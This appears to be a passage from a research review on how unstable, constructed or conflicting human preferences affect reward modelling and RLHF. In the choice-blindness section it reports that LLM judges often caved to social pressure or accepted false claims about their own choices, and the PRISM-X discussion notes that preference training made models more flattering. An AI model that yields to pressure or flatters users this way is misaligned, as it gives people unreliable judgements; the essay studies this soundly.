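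The psychologist Slovic described a different problem in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). People may care about several features of the options without having decided how to trade them off, so they work out a preference when someone asks, using whatever considerations come to mind. That preference responds to real features of the options, but other features may stand out the next time someone asks, and the answer may change.

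The best-known evidence is the preference reversal, which Lichtenstein and Slovic described in 1971. Suppose bet A offers a 90% chance of $10 and bet B offers a 10% chance of $90, so both are worth $9 on average. When people choose between bets like these, many take A because they will probably win. But when asked for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, the same people often name a higher price for B, say $15 compared with $8 for A. A common explanation is that people think about the size of the prize when they name a price and about the chance of winning when they choose.

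Someone who stood by all these answers would be easy to exploit. A trader could sell them B for $15, swap it for A, which they say they prefer, and then buy A from them for $8. They would have lost $7 and own neither A nor B.

Random error can't easily explain this, because it should produce reversals in both directions, but people much less often choose B and then ask a higher price for A. How the question is asked changes the answer predictably, and neither answer is obviously the real preference. A model that gives each bet a single score cannot match both answers.

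People's judgements of chatbots also depend somewhat on how researchers ask. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four language models side by side, then ranked the models and rated each one from 0 to 100. The highest-rated model was also ranked first in only 68.8% of trials, although both answers were about the same conversations. But this looks more like noise than a preference reversal, because both methods put the four models in the same order on average.

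### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four kinds. Their examples come from PRISM, an earlier dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). In each example below, one person gave different scores to the same answer.

| Kind of response | Example | Suggested treatment |
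|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's message | Fix the task or screen the raters |
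| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement | Train on it |

The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave identical replies from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference. These counts cover only inconsistent cases, so they do not measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels. The overall rate of inconsistency is also unclear, because the main analysis found differences of at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs of similar items, while an appendix reports 55% of about 44,000 pairs.

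The classification relies heavily on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classed as non-attitudes, but generic content was one of the reasons for classing a case that way. A simpler explanation for scores of 10 and 100 is that the person wasn't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies also occur among raters who pass attention checks.

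Another possible explanation is that people in PRISM scored each reply partly by comparison with the others on the screen. They rated up to four replies at once by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing any numbers. A plain greeting might get 100 next to three confused replies and 50 next to three charming ones, even if the person's preferences never changed.

### The same request in different words

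For a second test, Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar prompts. They judged that three pairs made essentially the same request in different words.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
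|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

One rater scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues see large differences like this as a sign of constructed preferences, because raters seem to respond to the wording instead of the request. The average scores for the reactor prompts differ by almost 15 points, which supports this interpretation. But the averages for the app prompts are nearly the same, so individual raters' large differences mostly cancelled out. Random error would produce this result, although the wording may also have affected different people in opposite ways.

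### Removing the most inconsistent raters

The paper's most striking claim is that removing the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To score inconsistency, the researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of their scores picked at random}}$$

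Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. Raters with below-median ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency, so it will not average out.

But the ratio compares scores for different prompts, and the prompts in a theme aren't equally harmful. The PluriHarms prompts were deliberately written to range from completely benign to clearly harmful. Suppose one rater gives five self-harm prompts scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, according to how dangerous each one is, and spreads their scores similarly in every other theme. Another gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 10. The first rater's ratio is about 1 and the second's is 0. The filter would remove the first rater, even if they would give exactly the same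 scores next week.

The filter could therefore be biased towards people who condemn whole topics, which might explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter. This explanation also fits Ghafouri and colleagues' model of the ratio, in which differences between themes accounted for more of the variance than differences between raters (0.036 compared with 0.008). One would expect this if the ratio partly measures how much the prompts in a theme vary.

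The 18.6% figure is also hard to reconcile with the details. In simulations that drew five raters at a time, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The two add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% seems to combine both comparisons. Removing a random half of the raters would probably change some verdicts too, since nearly two thirds of the prompts were designed to be borderline.

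Repeating some prompts would avoid the main problem. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats would be enough to spot someone who answers at random, but too few to separate raters with similar consistency, because a rater who is consistent 80% of the time could easily score 70% or 90%.

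### Choice blindness

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters' explanations of their choices are good evidence that they have real preferences. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. Four times per person, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better.

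People noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The swapped answer wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, yet the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The explanations were more mixed than one would expect from the 9%. In 21% of the swaps, people gave reasons that fitted the answer they were shown, as in the Lucifer case. In 34.5%, their reasons still fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so they seemed to remember something about it even though they did not object. In the rest, they made vague remarks such as "Good response. I like it". Some people described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, including nine who had not objected to any of them. Language models did most of the sorting of explanations, and Wu checked it by hand.

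This is good evidence that a rater's explanation does not confirm their choice. It is weaker evidence that the choice was arbitrary, because Wu made the swap after the person had chosen. Someone can have a good reason for choosing an answer and then fail to notice when a web page shows a different one. The page also showed only one answer, which made comparison harder. Earlier experiments with faces are more relevant here because, according to Wu, swapped choices influenced what people chose later. This suggests that believing they had made a choice helped to create a preference.

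Developers sometimes use language models instead of human raters, so Wu also tested 15 of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. After each model had picked an answer and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had picked the other one. Nine of the models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. But the models could still see their earlier explanations. When the first reply contained only a choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also accepted the claim significantly more often. Six models almost always caught the error, whether or not they had explained their choice.

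Social pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time. Replacing people with AI judges of this kind would therefore not guarantee stable preferences, although developers can at least avoid putting this pressure on the judge.

### What reversed labels did to reward models

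In a separate experiment, Wu randomly reversed some labels in Anthropic's data and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average score gap for a small model (DeBERTa), and reversing 33% halved it for a larger one (Gemma 2 2B). Accuracy changed much less. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%.

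Wu sees this as a hidden failure, because developers usually check accuracy and would not notice the damage. But the flip model described earlier predicts roughly this pattern. Reversing a quarter of the labels halves small score gaps and shrinks large ones further, while the better answer still scores higher. Much of the shrinkage is therefore a change of scale, which matters less if the developer only wants to pick the best answer.

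To see the effect on outputs, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then used each reward model to pick the best answer to each prompt. A reward model trained on the original labels scored these picks. Using the model trained on the original labels to pick answers raised the score by 0.335, though it shared its training data with the scoring model, which gave it an advantage. The gain shrank as Wu reversed more labels and disappeared at 50%, where the labels were no better than random.

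The highest score from the faulty reward models still rose when there were more answers to pick from, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of eight. A developer who watched only those scores would think that selection was working. Even the model trained on random labels tended to score longer answers higher.

Wu also found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did much more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. This is worrying if unstable preferences are most common on close pairs. However, Wu reversed every label in each group, while a rater who wavers between two close answers would give the opposite label only some of the time. Neither experiment shows how many real labels are wrong, because a swap on the explanation page leaves the recorded choice unchanged.

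### Changing answers about who gets a kidney

The best evidence on how people's value judgements change comes from asking them the same questions more than once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, but each of their studies had fewer than 50 participants. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version in *Moral Change or Noise?* and analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, typically about two days apart. They left out sessions in which people failed an attention check.

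Each session had 60 pairs of imaginary patients who differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and life expectancy after a transplant. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured one patient, and less consistent when some features favoured one patient and some favoured the other.

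Even these rates produce frequent changes of answer. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 32% of the time, which matches the rate of changed choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

### Telling simpler reasoning from random change

To find out whether people were wavering or had changed how they decided, Keswani and colleagues used each person's 60 answers from a session to fit a simple model of how much weight that person gave each feature. They then measured how often a person's models from two sessions made the same prediction, adjusting for chance. If two models make the same prediction on 90% of new pairs and would do so on 50% by chance, the adjusted score is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

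They also used entropy to measure how many features each person relied on. Entropy is 0 if one feature has all the weight, 0.69 if two features share it equally, and 2.08 if all eight do. A fall in entropy means the person's reasoning, or at least the model of it, has become simpler. The researchers then divided people into four groups by splitting each measure of stability at its median.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Pattern over time |
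|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features, but started with more |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features, with shifting weights |

The first two groups seem to have simplified their reasoning. In the third, people's answers varied but their general approach did not, which looks most like random noise. The fourth group is the hardest to interpret. Sixty answers give only rough estimates of eight weights, so someone who answers erratically will appear to change their approach even if they never do. Keswani and colleagues report that this group's changes in weights accumulated strongly over time, but their measure is a running total, so it can only go up.

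Another result suggests that some people's preferences did change. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less often, with a correlation of −0.12. If all the differences came from random noise, it should not matter whether the sessions were two days or a week apart.

People with unstable choices were also harder to predict. Neural networks each trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the fourth group than for the first. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices, though it did worse than the individual networks for all four groups. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, because even a perfect model of someone's usual choices will be wrong whenever that person departs from them. But in three of four tests, predictions for the fourth group also got worse with time after training, which constant noise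 would not cause.

### Why a weak preference may still be worth learning

Defenders of the standard approach have a good reply to much of this evidence. They can say that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a random utility model can learn it without assuming it was settled in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues mostly accept this reply for constructed preferences.

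*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives the reply some support. People who had called one answer "much better" picked it again after three days 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for those who had called it "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, this difference could be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if weaker preferences were less stable. People could also answer "about the same" the second time, so some of the changes may not have been reversals.

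Ghafouri and colleagues object that a random utility model does not separate weak preferences from non-attitudes. How much this matters depends on how people answer when they have no opinion. Suppose 60% of raters have a preference and pick A over B 90% of the time, while the other 40% have no opinion. If the second group picks at random, A gets 74% of the labels, and the score gap between A and B is 1.05 instead of the 2.20 that the first group alone would give. The gap is too small, but A still scores higher. If the second group always picks the longer answer and that happens to be B, A gets only 54% of the labels and the gap almost disappears.

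Their other objection is that people's answers can vary with things a system should not learn, such as wording or the order of the options. The 75% also depends on which contexts a developer includes. A rater might prefer A when thinking about accuracy and B when thinking about kindness. If the instructions stress accuracy, the rater will pick A every time, and the preference will look certain. The 75% is useful only if the mix of contexts in which raters judge answers is roughly the same as the mix in which people will use the system.

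Some judgements are much more stable than the examples so far suggest. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the answers in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, whereas ratings picked at random would be that close only about half the time. This fits Ghafouri and colleagues' view that instability depends on the question, since judging similarity involves fewer conflicting values than judging which answer is better.

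People's general views on how AI should behave seem fairly stable too. In 2023, each participant in *PRISM-X* wrote a short description of how they wanted AI to behave. When they saw it again two years later, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although 47% made some edits. The 92% may be a little high, since Wu's participants readily endorsed answers they had not chosen.

### Which answer should count

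A person who changes their mind after careful thought hasn't made an error, so a system that averages their old and new answers may match neither view. Keswani and colleagues argue that the right response depends on why the person changed. People who relied on fewer features in later sessions may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired, and their choices look the same either way. Their later answers should count in the first case, but their earlier ones are a better guide in the second.

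Keswani and colleagues discuss technical methods that each suit a different explanation of why people's answers vary. Giving recent choices more weight makes sense if people are learning, and so does using methods that resist noise if they are wavering. Other methods model how people learn their own preferences and aim for the view they will eventually settle on. For people whose answers still vary, Keswani and colleagues suggest either asking more questions until their views settle, or using their current views and pointing out the inconsistencies to them.

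Always following a person's latest answer is also risky because the system may have influenced it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through interacting with AI. If a system's only goal is to satisfy the preferences people express, it can succeed by changing what they want. The paper also warns that a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

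*PRISM-X* shows how this could happen. Training on people's preferences made the models somewhat more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and people rated conversations with these traits higher. If users gradually came to expect flattery, they would favour even more of it in their latest ratings.

One alternative is to give more weight to what people say they want in general. PRISM found that the qualities people called important in a survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring particular answers. The paper suggests that the topic, the models or the design of the task may explain some of this mismatch. General statements are also often too vague to settle a choice. For example, knowing that someone wants AI to be both honest and kind doesn't settle how it should tell them that their novel is dull.

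Developers could instead show people their own conflicting choices and ask which they stand by. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, because choices alone don't show why someone changed their answer. Wu's experiment suggests that developers should show both answers together, without saying which came last, in case people tend to defend whatever they believe they chose.

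## Whether noise, error and disagreement can be told apart

The usual preference data often can't show whether conflicting answers come from wavering, mistakes or lasting differences between people.

Suppose two large groups of people compare answers A and B. In one, the wavering group, each person picks A 70% of the time. In the other, the divided group, 70% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. If each person gives one label, about 70% of the labels will be for A in both groups. Collecting one label each from more people won't help us tell the groups apart.

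Asking the same people twice will tell the two groups apart. In the wavering group, a person's two answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. In the divided group, they always match.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds that some people may also have no preference and guess because they have to pick something. All four groups below give 70% of their labels to A.

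| Group | Two different people agree | One person gives the same answer twice | Answers that are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 58% | 58% | none |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 58% | 100% | none |
| 40% always pick A, 60% always guess | 58% | 70% | 60% |
| Everyone guesses 60% of the time and otherwise picks A | 58% | 58% | 60% |

Agreement between different people is the same in every row, so it can't be used to tell the rows apart. Repeating the question still doesn't distinguish the top row from the bottom one; only a "no preference" option would. Saravanan and colleagues prove that with single labels and a 70–30 split, anywhere from none to 60% of the answers could be guesses.

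They also show how to measure lasting disagreement. Let $m$ be a person's chance of picking A minus their chance of picking B, and let τ be the variance of $m$ between people. Then

$$P(\text{two people differ}) - P(\text{one person differs from themselves}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

In the wavering group, both probabilities are 0.42, so τ is zero. In the divided group, the left side is 0.42 − 0, so τ is 0.84, the highest value possible with a 70–30 split.

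Because the formula still holds after averaging over many pairs, a developer can estimate the lasting disagreement in a whole dataset with only a few judgments per pair. For example, two people could judge each of 1,000 pairs, and one of them could judge each pair again later. Classifying a single pair is much harder. Saravanan and colleagues' worst-case guarantee requires about 9,000 repeats of one pair at the margins used in their simulations, although those simulations used at most 64. A developer can't apply the formula to the published figures given earlier, because the 68% self-agreement after three days and the 73% agreement between OpenAI's raters come from different datasets.

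The method assumes that people judge afresh the second time. If 30% of people in the wavering group remembered their earlier choice and repeated it, self-agreement would rise from 58% to 71%, and the group would seem to have some lasting disagreement. A rater who always picks the left-hand answer also seems to have firm opinions, unless the developer swaps the sides for the second showing. A rater who always picks the longer answer would look consistent even after the swap.

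### What pooling does to strong preferences

Developers usually train one reward model on everyone's labels. Suppose three people have score gaps between A and B of +6, −2 and −2, where positive numbers favour A. The average is +0.67, so A is better for the group. With β = 1, the first person picks A 99.8% of the time and the other two each pick it 12% of the time. A therefore wins only 41% of the pooled choices, and a reward model trained on them will give B the higher score.

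This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. If the first person's gap were +2 instead of +6, A would win 37% of the choices, so tripling the strength of that preference adds only four percentage points. *The Sign Estimator* describes the effect as a weighted average of people's utilities, and its formula gives less weight to people with strong preferences. (*The Sign Estimator* (2025) assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features.)

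The example also assumes that all three people are equally consistent. If the first person's β were 3, the same choices would imply a true gap of +2, the average gap would be −0.67, and B would be the right answer. So even if we knew each person's choice rates exactly, we would still have to decide how to compare strength of preference between people before we could say which answer is better for the group.

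Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns in general from pooled data. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what mood they are in. They prove that if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is its average chance of beating another answer.

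The proof uses the cross-entropy loss. Let $s_a$ be the score of answer $a$, and let $p_{ab}$ be the share of choices that favour $a$ over $b$. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to every score is zero, which means that for each answer

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(s_a - s_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p_{ab}$$

The right side is proportional to the Borda count. The left side is larger for answers with higher scores, so ranking answers by score must give the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

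*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this ranking favours an answer that nobody likes very much. In the example, three equally common types of people want summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for people who like long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for people who like short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
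| Utility for people who slightly prefer medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average chance of beating another length | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but get the highest score, although only just.

The ranking also depends on which answers developers choose to compare. Shirali and colleagues estimated the preferences of political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 of them, changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could change the ranking, and for 136 it could change the top option. Collecting more data would not remove this effect.

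Random noise can be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training ranks answers by average utility if the hidden variation is independent, has the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution is not too unusual in shape. Disagreement often breaks the second condition, because people differ more about some answers than others. In their example, a chatbot gives college admissions advice. Information about grants for low-income students matters greatly to a few users and slightly annoys the rest, so pooled training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

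They also propose detecting hidden context with a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of one score. They tested two versions on Anthropic's data, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version, the answers' text explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop revealed a conflict even though the model had no information about which question the raters were answering.

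Siththaranjan and colleagues then scored each answer by the bottom of its range, so that it had to do well on both criteria. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into misbehaving, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the better of the two cautious models. That cautious model was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. However, a wide range doesn't identify its cause, because one person's inconsistent answers also widen it.

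### How much pooling can cost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case. They put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same β. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means the average utility could have been three times as high.

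If each person gives one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

even with labels from unlimited numbers of people. The table compares this limit with the guarantee that Gölz and colleagues prove for RLHF when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Best guarantee for any method | Guarantee for RLHF |
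|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as people become more consistent. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, explain that very consistent choices make it hard to tell how strong a preference is, as in the tea and coffee example. When choices are less consistent (low β), the logistic curve is almost straight over the range of utilities, so averaging people's choices is nearly the same as averaging their utilities.

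A case with β = 5 shows how the loss arises. Suppose 2.5% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. When the special answer is compared with an ordinary one, the minority almost always picks the special answer, while the majority picks the ordinary one slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel out, so every comparison splits 50–50. The special answer is worth about 2.5 times as much as any other on average, but single labels can't identify it.

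RLHF can do far worse when it penalises moving away from the starting model, and the distortion grows exponentially in β. Suppose β is 10 and two people in every 10,000 value answer B at 1 and answers A and C at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, A and B both lose almost every time, but the minority makes B win slightly more often (0.025% of the time, compared with 0.022% for A). B therefore gets a higher score than A, although A is worth about 500 times as much on average. If the starting model rarely writes C and the penalty stops the trained model from learning to, RLHF will favour B.

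Gölz and colleagues find that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the penalty. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score.

Gölz and colleagues designed the examples to be as bad as possible, so losses on real preferences may be much smaller. Brodkey and colleagues took people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with their own method, which can serve different coffees to different known groups.

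Shirali and colleagues show that developers can recover the exact average score gap if someone of every type labels each pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the odds that one person picks A are $e^{\Delta}$, where Δ is that person's score gap. Multiplying the individual odds gives the odds of everyone picking A against everyone picking B. For the three people with gaps of +6, −2 and −2, this gives $e^{6-2-2} = e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1. The natural logarithm of these odds is 2, and dividing by three gives +0.67, the true average.

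A developer could therefore train a modified version of DPO on unanimous labels alone. But these three people would be unanimous only 1.6% of the time, so the developer would discard more than 98% of the labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of people, any DPO-style loss that reliably leads to the right language model has to ignore every case where people disagree.

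Developers can get around the problem by training a separate reward model for each type of person and averaging the scores, which uses all the labels but takes more computation. They can also accept an approximate answer. Shirali and colleagues partially correct DPO using an estimate of how much preferences vary, which requires only pairs of labels from the same person.

They also tested training on unanimous labels with Llama 3 8B and three artificial types of rater, who liked long, short and medium-length text. The trained model matched the true average on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for DPO. However, they drew new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, and the comparison doesn't account for the labels they discarded.

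### Whether behaviour can separate a preference from a bias

Researchers can use repeated questions and rater identities to separate passing variation from lasting differences, but a bias can last as long as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone can never distinguish bias from preference. They treat behaviour as the result of both what a person values and how the person turns those values into actions.

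Suppose someone takes the lift to the third floor every morning. Here are four explanations.

| Explanation | What the person values | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | The lift more than the stairs | Picks what they value most |
| Reversed | The stairs more than the lift | Picks what they value least |
| Empty | Neither | Takes the lift whatever they value |
| Short-sighted | Fitness more than comfort | Gives too much weight to effort they must make now |

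All four explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching for another year would not help tell them apart. A system that accepted the reversed explanation would do the opposite of what a sensible person wanted.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The empty explanation is that program plus a line or two, so it is close to the minimum length. The reversed explanation is about as short as the sensible one, because it needs only two extra minus signs.

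They argue that the true explanation is probably longer than these, because it has to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. This step is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is very short. But the problem would remain even if the true explanation were the simplest, because its reversed version would be almost as simple.

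One reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend, is to add assumptions. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. Assuming only that people usually choose what they value more would rule out the reversed explanation. The Bradley-Terry model includes this assumption, and Horter and colleagues' method adds the assumption that psychologists have correctly identified certain biases.

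The answer depends on the assumptions, and people don't always agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which participants disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Another reply is to collect other kinds of data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the one hand that beats hers. She would match the bet with either of these opposite goals. If researchers could see whether she judged her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, they could tell which goal she had.

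This is a good reason to study how people decide as well as what they choose. But researchers would still have to make assumptions to know what the activity in Alice's brain represents. Asking her has a similar problem, because speech is also behaviour, and a listener has to assume she is honest and understands her own motives.

*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) combines both replies. It assumes that an intuitive system and a deliberate one both influence every choice. Then choices between two options alone do not reveal the deliberate system's ranking, but comparing them with choices among three options does. This result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because the two-system model is itself an extra assumption.

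Developers can also accept a range of answers instead of a single one, which statisticians call partial identification. In the earlier example about length, raters' choices followed a score that peaked at 250 words, but some of their liking for length was a bias. Suppose psychologists could establish only that the bias adds between 0 and 1 to an answer's score for every hundred words. The best length would then be between 200 and 250 words. The developer wouldn't know the exact preference, but could safely reject a model that writes 300-word answers.

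### Keeping disagreement in the data

Language researchers use the term human label variation for disagreement that comes from legitimate differences between people and not from mistakes. In an example from *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), 100 people read that technological advances generally come in waves and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics do too. Eighty-two said yes, 17 said that the second statement neither follows from the first nor conflicts with it, and one said that the two conflict. The answer depends on whether electronics has to behave like technology in general, and careful readers can differ about that.

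A majority label would record this as a plain yes. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank argue that developers should publish each rater's labels, recruit raters who reflect the people the system will serve, and preserve the diversity of human values for its own sake. They report that researchers who examined disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 attributed fewer than a quarter to pure error. Developers who keep only the majority label also can't recover minority views or combine the individual labels differently later.

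The drawback of keeping every label is that the careless ones stay in too, and some of the usual evidence for human label variation does not separate carelessness from genuine disagreement very well. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), for example, cites a finding that disagreement about sentences like the one on electronics persists as researchers collect more ratings. This rules out a fluke in a small sample, but the wavering group would also keep splitting 70–30 however many people joined it. Persistence alone therefore does not show that individuals hold different views.

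Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used better data for this purpose in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. Four raters had labelled 500 pairs of sentences and written a reason for each label. Two months later, the same raters judged everyone's labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. If a rater rejects their own earlier label, it was probably a mistake. If they still accept it but others don't, the raters probably interpret the sentences differently.

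According to the fitted models, a typical rater disagreed with the consensus on about 18% of labels but later rejected only about 7% of their own. Disagreement with the consensus was much more common on some sentence pairs than others, while the labels raters later rejected were spread almost evenly across pairs. Both results suggest that raters stood by many of the labels that a majority vote would count as errors. However, the 7% is a rough estimate (95% interval 2% to 21%) because there were only four raters. A rater who accepts almost any reason for a label will also seem to make few mistakes.

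*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined the same four raters and found that they used the labels in different proportions. Their agreement was moderate, with kappa values between 0.31 and 0.41.

Without written reasons, researchers have to look for patterns across many labels. On a single pair, a thoughtful dissenter and a careless rater look the same, but the dissenter's answers should be predictable over many pairs. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreement. On artificial data, its model recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining answers. It is less clear how well this would work for raters whose opinions are unusual for their background, because they could still look careless.

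*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats a label as an error if the chosen answer has a lower quality grade than the rejected one, and treats other differences in grades as real disagreement. This simple rule will catch many slips, but research on preference reversals suggests that people can sincerely grade one option higher and choose the other, so the rule may also count some sincere answers as errors.

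Missing answers can also look like disagreement. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that much of the apparent disagreement arose because one rater had left most items blank. A blank might mean that the rater saw no emotion in the text or that they skipped it, so the paper recommends recording the two cases separately.

### What each kind of data can separate

| Data | What it can separate | What it leaves mixed together |
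|---|---|---|
| Single anonymous labels | More popular answers from less popular ones | Wavering, lasting disagreement, guesses and biases |
| Repeats by the same person | Wavering from lasting differences, if people answer afresh | Opinions, biases and fixed habits, such as always picking the longer answer |
| Rater identities across many pairs | People with different patterns of choice from each other, and from people who answer at random | Tastes and biases; strong preferences and unusually consistent choices |
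| A "no preference" option | Guesses from real choices, if people use the option when it applies | Ties, refusals and answers that people find impossible to compare |
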